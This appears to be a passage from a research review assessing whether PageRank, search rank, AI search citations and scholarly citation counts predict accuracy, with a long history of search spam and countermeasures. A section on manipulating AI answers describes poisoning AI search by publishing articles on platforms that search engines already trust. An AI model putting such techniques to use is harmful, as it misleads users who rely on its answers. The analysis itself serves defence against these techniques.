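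In a second study, *Automated Assessment of the Quality of Depression Websites*, Griffiths, Tang and colleagues applied the same guidelines to 30 new sites from three directories. They chose six sites from each of five PageRank bands.

| Sites included | Number of sites | Correlation between PageRank and guideline score |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank above zero | 24 | 0.61 |
| All sites | 30 | 0.23 (could easily be chance) |

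Some of the six sites with a PageRank of zero must have had fairly good content to lower the correlation this much. Griffiths and colleagues left the six out of one analysis because some search marketing specialists believed that a zero was a special case rather than the bottom of the scale. But an agent can't ignore such sites, some of which might be new or specialised. At a correlation of 0.23, the site with the higher PageRank would be better only about 57% of the time.

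The samples are too small to show which correlation is closer to the true value. A correlation of 0.59 across 24 sites is compatible with a true value from about 0.25 to 0.80, and a correlation of 0.23 across 30 sites is compatible with one from about −0.14 to 0.54. The first study found a clear relationship even though it included three sites with a PageRank of zero.

Both studies probably overstate how much PageRank would help an agent choose between search results. The researchers deliberately included sites from across the PageRank scale, while pages near the top of a results list are likely to have more similar PageRanks. If those pages varied half as much in PageRank as the first study's sample did, the correlation of 0.59 would fall to about 0.34, and the page with the higher PageRank would be the better of two about 61% of the time.

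The guideline score also rises with coverage. A site with three correct statements and no errors would score 3 out of 20, while a longer site with 12 correct statements and several errors could score 12. Larger sites cover more and have more pages that others can link to, so size may explain part of the correlation.

PageRank may also be a proxy for the type of publisher. In the first study, sites run by organisations averaged 6.1 points and those run by individuals 1.5. Sites with a health professional involved averaged 7.2 and the rest 1.4. If organisations also attract more links, an agent that already knows who runs a site might learn little more from its PageRank. Griffiths and Christensen had too few sites to separate these effects.

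Griffiths and colleagues were mainly testing software that scored sites by their text, using words and phrases that were common on good depression pages and rare elsewhere. Its scores correlated at 0.85 with the guideline scores, and adding PageRank did not improve the prediction. But the software's word list included the names of all the treatments with good evidence behind them, and the guideline scale counted correct statements about treatments, so some agreement was inevitable. The researchers acknowledge that publishers could write pages to raise their scores. Adding the right words to a page is quicker than getting respected sites to link to it.

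### Carpal tunnel syndrome and breast cancer

*Consumer health information on the Internet about carpal tunnel syndrome* (Frické, Fallis and colleagues, 2005) also found that websites with many incoming links tended to be more accurate, as did those with a high toolbar score. Orthopaedic surgeons judged the accuracy and completeness of 116 websites about this wrist condition, and the researchers tested 29 possible indicators. The medical credentials of the author or sponsor were not associated with accuracy.

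One or two of the 29 indicators could have passed by chance, but the result for links is more convincing because the depression studies and the earlier work on library reference questions had similar results. However, the surgeons' standard included completeness, as in the depression studies.

Research on breast cancer sites gave less support for treating popularity as a sign of accuracy. For *Quality and accuracy of breast cancer information on the World Wide Web*, Meric, Bernstam and colleagues took the top 200 Google results for "breast cancer" in about 2001 and examined the 184 that were accessible. They found inaccurate medical information on 13% of commercial sites, 3% of university, medical centre or government sites, and none of the non-profit sites.

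The same team divided the results into more and less popular groups, using Google rank and two counts of incoming links. The higher-ranked sites more often described ongoing clinical trials (27% compared with 12%) and offered help with the psychological effects of the disease (48% compared with 23%). But popular sites were no more likely to name their authors, give references, show how current their information was or disclose who was behind them. The researchers concluded that popularity was associated with the type of content but not its quality.

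These quality measures concern documentation, so the comparison doesn't directly test accuracy. Whether popularity predicts accuracy would have been hard to test in this sample anyway. The error rates imply that only about 12 of the 184 sites were inaccurate, and all 184 were in Google's top 200, so they covered a narrow range of popularity.

Meric and colleagues did find some connection between documentation and accuracy. Errors appeared on 10% of sites that met fewer than three of four documentation criteria, compared with 2% of the others, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

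### Scoring websites by their facts

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Google researchers Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) instead scored sites by whether their facts appeared to be correct. Their software extracted statements in a fixed form, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", and compared the values different pages gave for the same item.

In the paper's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan. A simplified version of the method works like this:

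1. Assume that every source is right 80% of the time and that there are ten possible wrong answers, all equally likely. A source then gives the true answer with probability 0.8 and any particular wrong one with probability 0.02.
2. Work out which answer is more likely. Each page makes its own answer 40 times more likely relative to a rival. The American answer leads by two pages, so the odds in its favour are 40 × 40, or 1,600 to 1.
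3. Score each source by the average probability of its facts. A site with nine facts at 99% and one at 1% would score about 89%.
4. Repeat the calculation with the new scores, so that sources with better records count for more.

The full method also estimates how often the extraction software misreads a page. These misreadings were far more common than errors on the pages themselves. In the Obama example, five extraction programs read eight pages and returned "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. Counting the results would give a tie, which the method breaks by giving less weight to the programs that make more mistakes.

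Dong and colleagues used this to score 5.6 million websites from 2.8 billion extracted facts. In a random sample of 2,000 sites, they found almost no relationship between the scores and PageRank.

They also looked at sites where the two measures disagreed. They checked ten facts from each of 100 sites with fact-based scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 gossip sites from a published list, 14 were in the top 15% of all sites by PageRank, but all had fact-based scores in the bottom half.

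The finding that 20 of 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 is weaker evidence against PageRank than it seems, because it isn't compared with the share of all websites above 0.5. If that share were only 5%, trustworthy sites, at 24%, would be almost five times as likely as the average site to score above 0.5. Over half of all sites had fact-based scores above 0.8, so a gossip site in the bottom half could still have most of its facts right.

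The fact-based score is itself a proxy. Dong and colleagues had no independent standard for the quality of whole sites, so they compared their scores with PageRank. Their method relies heavily on agreement between pages and treats the pages as independent, although many sites copy from one another, a problem they describe as unsolved at this scale. Errors in the fact-based scores would also make any real relationship between links and accuracy look weaker than it is.

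### How both results can be right

The depression studies compared sites on one subject, while Dong and colleagues compared sites of every kind. Links could predict accuracy within a subject and still fail to predict it across the web, as in this invented example:

| Site | PageRank (0–10) | Share of facts that are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Small botany site | 2 | 70% |
| Large botany site | 4 | 90% |
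| Small gossip site | 6 | 60% |
| Large gossip site | 8 | 80% |

Within each subject, the site with more links is 20 percentage points more accurate. Across all four sites, the correlation between links and accuracy is exactly zero, because gossip attracts more links than botany. An agent answering a question about orchids should prefer the better-linked botany site, but it should not trust the gossip sites more than either botany site.

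The standards also differed. Dong and colleagues chose not to penalise sites for having few facts, so a small site with five correct facts could get a high score, but it would do badly against 20 guideline statements. PageRank may be better at finding thorough sites than sites that avoid mistakes.

Who made the links may also matter. Editors had chosen the depression sites for a directory, and many of the links to them probably came from health organisations and people who knew the subject. Across the web as a whole, far more links come from people with no particular interest in accuracy. This explanation is plausible, but neither team examined who made the links.

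PageRank is most defensible for comparing sites on the same subject. Even then, most of the supporting evidence comes from health sites that researchers collected before 2005, when far fewer publishers had an incentive to obtain links artificially.

### Can models recognise well-linked sites?

Most agents don't receive PageRank scores, but a model may have learned which sites are prominent. Yao and colleagues tested this with five open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, using 10,000 web domains from a Chinese search dataset. In one test, a model received ten domains, one at each PageRank level from 0 to 9, and had to score their authority.

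Qwen3-32B achieved the highest rank correlation, 0.75, when it saw only the domain names and scored them in pairs. Adding text from each site lowered this to 0.70. When Qwen3-8B had to put a whole list in order, adding text lowered its correlation from 0.54 to 0.20. The correlations probably fell because the text drew the models' attention to style and other surface features.

Adding text made little difference when the larger Qwen models scored one domain at a time, but it helped in comparing two domains with similar PageRanks. Qwen3-32B picked the better-linked of two such domains 37% of the time from the names alone, which is worse than guessing, and 73% of the time with text. The correlation of 0.75 therefore comes from lists with very large differences in PageRank, such as a national newspaper next to an obscure shop. Search results will often have PageRanks closer together than that.

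Yao and colleagues then tested whether judgements of authority lead to better answers. They wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on medicine, science and current affairs, such as whether vitamin D prevents heart disease and cancer. For each question they collected ten pages through Bing, deliberately mixing sites with high and low PageRank. The model scored the pages in one of three ways, and only the highest-scoring pages were available when it answered. These are the results with three pages:

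| Model | All ten pages | Most relevant | Most useful for answering | Most authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3% | 45.0% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0% | 58.3% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.8% | 41.7% | 52.5% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 55.0% | 48.3% | 71.8% |

Choosing pages by authority raised every model's accuracy by 13 to 17 percentage points. Qwen3-8B, for example, answered 83 questions correctly instead of 64. Choosing by relevance made four of the five models less accurate than using all ten pages. This suggests that search rank may be a poor guide to accuracy, since search engines also favour pages that closely match the query.

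The filter used scores that the models gave to the pages' addresses, based on what they knew about the sites, rather than PageRank. The experiment therefore supports the models' own judgement of authority, not link counts. The questions also suited this kind of filter. Yao and colleagues chose subjects where obscure sites are likely to give plausible but wrong answers, and included more of those sites than an ordinary search might return. Like a list of permitted sites, the filter would fail on a question where the prominent source is wrong.

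### Can PageRank serve as the right answer?

A model's correlation with PageRank measures how well it judges authority only if PageRank itself measures authority well. The benchmark's own data cast doubt on this. The 378 government domains had an average PageRank of 5.68, slightly below the average of 6.00 for 34 social media sites.

The models' ratings differed from PageRank most clearly for official sites. Qwen3-14B gave government domains an average rating of almost 9. The education department of Xinjiang, a region of China, had a PageRank of 2, but Qwen3-32B rated it 9. Yao and colleagues think the high rating was right, because a local government office can be the definitive source on its own business even if few sites link to it.

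That seems reasonable, but it undermines the test. Either PageRank is right and the model made a large mistake about Xinjiang, or the model is right and its correlation with PageRank understates its ability. The researchers accept overruling PageRank for government sites because they are official, and for social media because it is open, so their idea of authority is broader than the one they measured.

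Some of the scores also look like errors. Spotify, one of the world's best-known music services, has a PageRank of zero in the dataset. Google stopped publishing toolbar scores in 2016, and Yao and colleagues got theirs from public search-marketing tools. A zero may mean missing data, as it may have in the depression study.

PageRank can serve as ground truth for how well linked a site is, but it is only one indicator, and an imperfect one, of the site's official standing, expertise or accuracy.

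### How much people trust the top results

People rely heavily on search rank. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that over 97% of clicks go to the first page of results. But clicks alone don't show that people's trust is misplaced, because the first results are often the most useful.

A 2007 eye-tracking experiment separated rank from relevance by showing college students Google results either in the normal order or with the top ten reversed. The students still favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions there were less relevant. They looked at the reversed lists more carefully but were less successful at finding the right answer. So people notice some of the decline in quality but don't fully correct for it. The experiment concerned relevance, so it doesn't establish how readily people believe a false claim because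 it comes first.

An AI-written answer replaces the list of search results with a single text, and its citations may partly replace rank as a signal of reliability. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes a large experiment in which adding reference links made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong or invented. Few readers are likely to discover these faults. Aral and colleagues also cite a Pew Research Center analysis in which people clicked an ordinary Google result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% when it didn't. That comparison is observational, and summaries may appear more often for questions that need no further reading.

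### Do AI search tools cite the top-ranked pages?

In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) ran 4,706 queries in September 2025 to compare the sources in AI answers with Google's ordinary results. On average, 53% of the domains cited by Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above its ordinary results, were missing from the top ten results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top 100. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a lower figure from an audit of 55,393 queries by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, in which nearly 30% of the domains did not appear on the first page.

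Grossman and colleagues compared individual pages for 11,500 queries, using Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = number of sources on both lists ÷ number of different sources on the two lists together

AI Overviews and ordinary Google results had a source overlap score of 0.18. Each list had about nine sources, so they typically shared about three. Google's Gemini chatbot scored 0.16 against the ordinary results and only 0.11 against AI Overviews, although Google makes all three.

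Overlap looks much greater when researchers combine all the queries first. In *Answer Bubbles* (2026), the 100 domains that AI Overviews cited most had a Jaccard similarity of 0.68 with the 100 most common in ordinary results. The figure for OpenAI's search model was 0.25. The same large sites, especially Wikipedia, appear repeatedly, but not always for the same questions.

When Grossman and colleagues compared Google with Microsoft's Bing on 100 queries, the two search engines' results overlapped even less than Google's ordinary results did with those of its AI systems. Low overlap therefore doesn't mean that AI search has stopped using ranking. Search engines rank pages by different criteria, so a page's rank depends partly on the search engine.

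AI search is also less consistent. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries two months later, only 18% of the pages in AI Overviews were the same, compared with 45% of ordinary results.

A site can also be missing for reasons unrelated to quality. Grossman and colleagues identified 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that Gemini never cited, all of which had blocked Google from using their content in Gemini's answers. An agent that searches through such a system can't count the absence of a well-known publisher as evidence against a claim.

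The studies disagree about whether AI search favours popular sites. Grossman and colleagues found that 37.8% of ordinary Google sources came from the 1,000 most popular domains, compared with 36.5% for AI Overviews and 27.9% for Gemini. Kirsten and colleagues also found that the sources in AI Overviews were slightly less popular. But Aral and colleagues, who ran 24,000 queries across 243 countries, found that AI search linked to the top 1,000 sites more often and to little-known sites less often.

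The studies also disagree about credibility. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), domains cited by AI Overviews had an average expert rating of 0.732 out of 1, compared with 0.611 for the first-page results shown alongside them. Aral and colleagues instead found fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones in AI search. For questions about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues found a small difference in the same direction. Among rated sources, 10.6% of those in ordinary results were questionable, compared with 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini.

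The teams used different queries and ratings, which could explain much of the conflict. The ratings also covered only about half of the first-page links in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* and about half of the sources in the study of politicians. If AI search replaces a rated newspaper with an unrated specialist site, the average ratings don't show whether the replacement was better.

For medical questions, the type of publisher gives some further evidence about accuracy. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), AI Overviews cited 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five. Ordinary results contained more pages from government health services and academic health systems, while AI Overviews cited more commercial health publishers. Commercial breast cancer sites had a higher error rate, so AI Overviews may be choosing less accurate pages. But that error rate was measured 25 years ago, and a modern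 commercial publisher may employ medical reviewers. To find out whether AI search chooses more accurate pages than ordinary ranking does, researchers would need to check the claims on pages that only one of them selects.

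## How did spammers manipulate search rankings, and how did search engines respond?

As a high search rank became worth more money, more people created links, and even whole websites, just to rank higher. Search spam means pages or links created to get a higher rank than the content deserves. Search engines have fought it since the 1990s, but when they fixed one signal, spammers usually started exploiting another.

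### Keyword stuffing and Google bombs

Early search engines found the pages that contained the words in a query and ranked them by how they used those words. A word counted for more in a heading than in ordinary text, and frequent repetition raised a page's rank. *Link Analysis*, a chapter of the textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets*, describes a shirt seller who adds the word "movie" to his page thousands of times, in the same colour as the background, so that people searching for films find his shirts. This trick, called keyword stuffing, took almost no effort and made early search engines nearly useless.

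Google relied less on a page's own text. It used PageRank and judged a page's subject partly by the words in and around links to it from other pages. The shirt seller could still create pages that linked to his shop with the word "movie", but those pages had little PageRank to pass on if nobody else linked to them.

Link text could also be manipulated, because a group of strangers could influence which searches led to someone else's page. Starting in 2003, bloggers linked to the official biography of President George W. Bush with the words "miserable failure", and it became Google's top result for that phrase. Most of these "Google bombs" were jokes or protests, and they worked best on phrases that few other pages competed for. Google reduced their effect in 2007, but they had shown that a coordinated group can easily fake a signal even when the publisher doesn't control it.

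### How a link farm raises a score

A link farm collects the small fixed amounts of score that PageRank gives to many pages and passes them to a single page. In the simplest design, *m* supporting pages each link only to a target page, and the target links back to all of them. Let *N* be the number of pages on the web, *d* the damping factor, *x* the score that reaches the target from outside the farm, and *y* the target's total score.

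1. The target passes on *dy*, so each supporting page receives *dy*/*m*, plus its fixed amount of (1 − *d*)/*N*.
2. Each supporting page sends *d* times its score back to the target. Together they send *d*²*y* + *d*(1 − *d*)*m*/*N*.
3. Adding the outside score gives *y* = *x* + *d*²*y* + *d*(1 − *d*)*m*/*N*. The target's own fixed amount is small enough to ignore.
4. Solving for *y* gives:

*y* = *x*/(1 − *d*²) + (*d*/(1 + *d*))(*m*/*N*)

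With *d* = 0.85, the farm multiplies the outside score by about 3.6 and adds 0.46 *m*/*N*. The average page on the web has a score of 1/*N*, so a farm with 1,000 supporting pages gives its target as much score as 460 average pages. If outside links bring in another 100/*N*, the farm increases that to 360/*N*. If the target did not link back to the supporting pages, the outside score would count only once and the 1,000 pages would add just 128/*N*.

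Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. They also calculated how much two spammers gain by cooperating, which some did for mutual benefit and others for a fee. By their formulas, the targets of two separate farms of 1,000 pages each score about 460/*N* apiece. If the targets link to each other instead of to their supporting pages, each scores about 850/*N*. The total score of the two farms is no higher, but less of it goes to the supporting pages.

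Since outside score is so valuable to a farm, spammers looked for ways to get links from honest sites. They posted links in comments on blogs and newspaper sites. Some also built "honey pots", copies of useful material, such as software manuals, with hidden links to spam. In 2005 the major search engines began to support a "nofollow" label, which a site could attach to links it didn't vouch for so that those links passed on no score.

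Others paid for links. In 2011 The New York Times reported that thousands of links on unrelated websites had helped the American retailer J.C. Penney rank first for searches such as "dresses". Google demoted the retailer's pages, and J.C. Penney said it had not authorised the links.

Search engines could also look for link farms directly. Davison and a colleague at Lehigh University developed software that started with pages whose incoming and outgoing links largely involved the same sites, then expanded the set to find the rest of the farm. But spammers can arrange a farm in many ways, so they have a reason to try another pattern once software recognises one.

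### TrustRank

A search engine can instead change the score so that farms gain less, without having to find them. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed starting from a few sites that a person had checked. They assumed that good sites seldom link to spam, because their owners have little reason to. The method works like this:

1. Software picks candidate sites from which a reader could reach many others by following links.
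2. A person inspects the candidates and keeps the good ones as "seeds".
3. The seeds share a total score of 1 equally, and every other site starts with zero.
4. Each site passes 85% of its score along its links, divided equally among them. The remaining 15% of the total goes back to the seeds.
5. The computer repeats the fourth step, 20 times in this study.

This is the PageRank calculation, except that only the seeds receive the fixed amount. The supporting pages in a farm now start with nothing, so the second term of the farm formula disappears and adding more pages no longer helps. The first term remains, so a farm can still multiply any trust it receives from outside by 3.6. This gives spammers a reason to buy links from trusted sites.

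In the paper's example of seven pages, one of the two seeds links only to a spam page. That spam page scores 0.13, higher than two of the four honest pages, which score 0.12 and 0. It also passes trust to two more spam pages. The researchers had in mind owners who were tricked into linking, but a sold link has the same effect because the calculation doesn't depend on why someone made the link. If the seed had linked to ten pages, the spam page would have received roughly a tenth as much trust. To prevent this entirely, the search engine has to discover the sale and then ignore the link or remove the seller from the seeds.

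Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista. Some of the candidate seeds, or starting points, were spam. Their owners had copied the whole of the Open Directory, a large list of sites compiled by volunteers, which made their sites look like excellent seeds. After removing sites that no major directory listed, the researchers inspected 1,250 candidates and kept 178. They required each seed to be run by an identifiable institution or company, because such sites were less likely to deteriorate.

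The researchers then ranked all the sites by PageRank and by TrustRank, divided each ranking into 20 groups, and checked a sample from each group. Spam made up almost 20% of the usable sample in the second-highest PageRank group and half in the ninth and tenth. The top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam. TrustRank was much less useful for obscure sites. Over a third of all sites had no incoming links, so the honest new sites among them scored zero, just as the spam did.

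One of the researchers judged the sample himself, which could have biased the results. A site counted as "good" if it wasn't spam, so the experiment didn't test whether the sites' claims were true.

### Content farms, Panda and Penguin

Content farms could rank well without fake links. Companies such as eHow generated articles based on popular searches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down 'low-quality' sites* (2011). In February 2011, Google responded with a change later known as Panda, which demoted sites that were copied or of little use and promoted original research and reporting. Google said in *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) that the change noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. It had just released a browser extension that let people block sites from their results. Google didn't use the extension's data to design Panda,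 but the change affected 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites. This is good evidence that Panda demoted sites people disliked, though they may have disliked them for reasons other than inaccuracy.

Two months later, Google (2011) began using the blocking data in its rankings in high-confidence cases. The data was then no longer an independent check, and anyone who wanted to hurt a competitor had a reason to block its site.

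In April 2012 Google targeted keyword stuffing and link schemes with a change called Penguin. It noticeably affected about 3.1% of queries in English and 5% in Polish, where spam was more common, according to Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012). One demoted site contained text that software had reworded into nonsense, along with unrelated links. Google refused to disclose the signals it used, which forced spammers to work by trial and error but also prevented outsiders from checking how well the signals worked.

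Penguin originally penalised whole sites, which could then wait a long time to be reassessed, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates Penguin, says it now runs in real time*. Google announced in *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* (2016) that Penguin would run continuously and discount spam instead of penalising the whole site. Penalties are a stronger deterrent because bought links can leave a site worse off than before. However, they also let someone harm a rival by buying bad links to its site. Discounting the links prevents this, but a spammer who gets caught loses only the money spent on them.

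### A year of product reviews

Many product reviews contain affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission when a reader clicks through and buys something. A high rank can therefore be lucrative even if the review is worthless. Fortune (2024) valued the search optimization business, which includes legitimate as well as manipulative work, at $76 billion in 2023.

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, measured how well search engines coped with manipulation. They ran 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023 and saved the top 20 results each time. They compared these with results from ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages only by their words, run on a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages. They also sorted the most frequent sites into categories, including spam.

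| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Spam among the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |

ChatNoir, which relied on word matching, the oldest and most easily faked signal, returned the least spam. It also found fewer reviews of any kind and had a smaller collection, which may explain part of the difference. Bevendorff and colleagues also point out that publishers optimise their pages for Google and Bing. Nobody earns money by ranking first on ChatNoir, which may be why word matching works there. In that case, it would fail again if a popular search engine went back to it.

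Google's updates helped, but mostly for a short time. After two updates in August and September 2022, several spam sites disappeared from the results, but pages with affiliate links slowly returned until the next update. Bing started with worse results and improved more over the year. Most of the spam sites were defunct by the end of the study. Losing a site's rank is a mild penalty for an owner who has already earned commissions from it and can start another.

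On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and more repetitive text, though neither feature could predict an individual page's rank. The researchers treated repetitive text as a sign of low quality, but they didn't test whether the recommended products were good.

*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), a later study of a different set of queries, also found little lasting improvement. The average quality of the sites in Google's results barely changed across three general ranking updates and two spam updates. After Google stopped showing a warning above some poor results, many of the same searches still returned low-quality sites, which suggests that Google dropped the warning without solving the problem. However, averages can hide improvements on particular subjects, and the results might have become worse without the updates.

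### Borrowed reputations and the 2024 policies

In *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), Google announced policies against three practices it had seen become more popular: scaled content abuse, expired domain abuse and site reputation abuse.

*Scaled content abuse* means publishing large numbers of unhelpful pages to gain search traffic, whether people or software write them. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes one such network in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a public collection of web text for training language models. The network accounted for 1.4 million documents, or 5.3% of the Slovak part. Software had assembled the pages from fragments about money, news and unrelated questions, and placed them on Google's free hosting service under names such as the Slovak for "how to get rich". A filter for near-duplicates missed them. A model trained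 on this text would learn from the spam even if it never ran a search.

In *expired domain abuse*, a spammer buys a domain that its owner has let lapse. Other sites often still link to it, so the buyer gets the old site's score along with its name. Google's examples, listed by Practical Ecommerce, include casinos on former school domains and medical products on former non-profit domains. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Report Spam Tool Adds Site Reputation & Expired Domains Abuse* (2024), the rule covers domains that someone repurposes mainly to manipulate rankings, with content of little or no value, so buying an old domain is not an offence in itself.

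*Site reputation abuse* means placing an outside company's pages on an established site to benefit from that site's rank. For example, a newspaper might let a marketing firm run a coupon section on its website. Bevendorff and colleagues found that magazines were the most common type of site among the new entries to their list of sites that appeared often in search results, and concluded that a separate section of low-quality reviews could be a lucrative side business for them.

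Google began enforcing the first two policies in March 2024 and gave publishers until May to comply with the third, as Search Engine Roundtable (2024) reported. At first, publishers could defend such pages by showing close involvement in producing them. Search Engine Land's *Google updates its spam policies document* quotes Google's explanation that this meant having the site's own staff, or freelancers working for them, create the content. In November 2024, Google removed this defence and said that no amount of oversight by the host would excuse the practice.

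Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) also told publishers that moving the offending pages to another established site might break the rule again, while moving them to a new domain with no reputation was far less likely to. The same text can therefore be acceptable on one domain and spam on another. The policy protects the link between a site's reputation and the people who earned it, whether or not the pages are accurate.

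News publishers have complained that Google uses this policy to demote their sites for legitimate commercial partnerships. The European Commission began investigating the policy under the EU's Digital Markets Act in November 2025. The publishers may be right in some cases, because a partner's pages can be useful and Google can't easily tell from outside who supervised them.

### Rules on manipulating AI answers

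In May 2026 Google extended its definition of spam to explicitly include attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in its search results. The definition already covered tricks to make Google rank content highly, as Schwartz shows by comparing the old and new wording in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google finished a general spam update the following month, but the update's completion doesn't show how much manipulation of AI answers it caught. PPC Land notes that Google has often announced spam rules before it could detect violations on a large scale.

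Manipulation of AI answers may also be harder to detect. Search spammers usually have to run or break into websites and build links to them. *GEOHunter* (2026) explains that people who want to influence an AI answer only need their articles to be among the pages it draws on. They can publish on platforms that search engines already trust, so there may be no link farm to find and no new domain to block. They benefit from the host's reputation with little or no effort, as in site reputation abuse.

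### Why some countermeasures lasted

The changes that lasted best made spammers obtain something they could not produce themselves. Anyone can repeat a word on their own page, but getting a respected site to link to it takes persuasion, deception or money. In the costly signalling model, TrustRank raises *b*, the cost of the cue to a dishonest publisher. It hardly changes *a*, the cost to an honest publisher, for sites that already have such links, but it raises *a* for honest new sites, which have none.

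Countermeasures that recognised a particular pattern stopped working sooner. Spammers rearranged their farms, and the review sites recovered between updates. These measures were still worthwhile because they limited how long a spam site could make money, but they worked only while the search engine kept revising them, so Google's decision to run Penguin continuously makes sense.

Spammers could eventually buy even the better signals. Once search engines gave weight to links from trusted sites and to a domain's reputation, site owners could sell links, and spammers could buy a reputable domain or rent a section of one. Search engines do not publish enough about their systems for outsiders to tell how much each fix contributed, so how durable any single fix is remains partly a matter of judgement.

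### What an agent can't see

Search engines made most of these repairs with data that a retrieval-augmented agent lacks. A search engine can detect a link farm from its map of the links between billions of pages. It can also compare a site with earlier copies and detect that a school's domain now advertises a casino. An agent receives only the few pages that its search tool returns, usually in their current form. It may have access to the links on those pages, but not to a list of the other pages that link to them.

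An agent therefore depends on the search engine's spam filter but has no information about its quality. Google's filter and rules don't protect an agent that uses another company's search tool. An operator who switches tools to save money may also get a weaker filter, as the differences in the table of product reviews suggest.

Expired domains are a particular risk for agents because a model's information about a site stops at the end of its training. A model that learned to associate a domain with a school or charity may still treat it as reliable after a casino buys it. Search engines have the same problem with old links, but they can lower the site's score as soon as they detect the change.

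Unlike the search engines of 2004, agents can interpret what a page says. A current model should easily notice casino advertisements on a school's website or a page of reworded nonsense. It will have more trouble with a fluent product review on a magazine's site, where nothing in the text shows who wrote it or who paid for it. Bevendorff and colleagues identified some sites that had probably been sold or hijacked by looking up old copies in the Internet Archive. An agent could do the same if its operator gave it access to the archive, but it would need an extra lookup for each unfamiliar site.

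## Do scholarly citation counts show that a finding is sound?

A scholarly citation should be harder to fake than a web link, because someone has to write a paper to make one. The people who cite papers also tend to know the subject. Some search tools already rely on citation counts. The literature-search agent in *AstaBench*, for example, uses them as one factor in ordering papers, so a model may read the most cited work on a subject first.

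This ordering helps only if sound findings attract more citations than unsound ones. Several teams have tested this by comparing the citation counts of studies that replicated with those of studies that didn't.

### What a citation count records

A citation records only that a later work lists an earlier one among its references. The later author may have built on the earlier work, disputed it or copied the reference from someone else's list. *Does evaluative scientometrics lose its main focus on scientific quality* reviews studies in which MacRoberts and MacRoberts found that scientists rarely or never cited some of the publications they used, and cited others mainly through secondary sources.

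Older papers have also had more time to collect citations. *Towards understanding the relation between citations and research quality in software engineering* therefore compares papers by their average citations per year. This only partly corrects for age, since citations don't arrive at an even rate.

Citation counts also vary by field. According to *The strike rate index*, the most cited article in a sample from human genetics had 1,768 citations, while the most cited one on the evolutionary tree of jellyfish and corals had 112. An agent that ranks papers from both fields by raw citation count could put a moderately cited genetics paper above the most cited paper on jellyfish and coral evolution.

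Most papers also have too few citations for the count to be informative. In psychology, nearly 40% of articles receive five or fewer citations in their first three years, and only 1.3% receive more than 50, according to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*. Small differences at the bottom of that range could easily come from things unrelated to the research. As examples, Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, mention the length of the title, whether it contains a colon, the size of the author's social network and activity on social media.

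Novelty is a bigger problem, because surprising findings can attract more citations and also be less likely to be true. Suppose a study detects real effects 80% of the time and reports an effect that isn't there 5% of the time. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 16. An unsurprising claim with a 50% chance of being true before the study rises to 94%, but a surprising one with a 10% chance rises only to 64%. If researchers cite the surprising result more because they find it more interesting, the finding with more citations is the one less likely to be true.

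### Do highly cited findings replicate?

Replicating a finding means testing the same claim again with new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 well-known journals between 2009 and 2018. By the most common standard, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, 49.3% of the papers replicated. Other definitions of success gave figures from 28.6% to 74.8%. A positive finding from a well-known journal in these fields therefore has roughly even odds of replicating, and citation counts are a useful cue only if they shift those odds.

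Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared citations with the results of three earlier replication projects, which covered psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Half of the 80 papers had failed to replicate. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed averaged 153 more Google Scholar citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The paper's wording, "cited 153 times less", is easy to misread as a ratio.

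Before the replications, experts who had read the papers bet on which findings would hold up, and their bets predicted the results well. The papers they doubted had more citations than the ones they expected to hold up. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, though they couldn't test this with their data.

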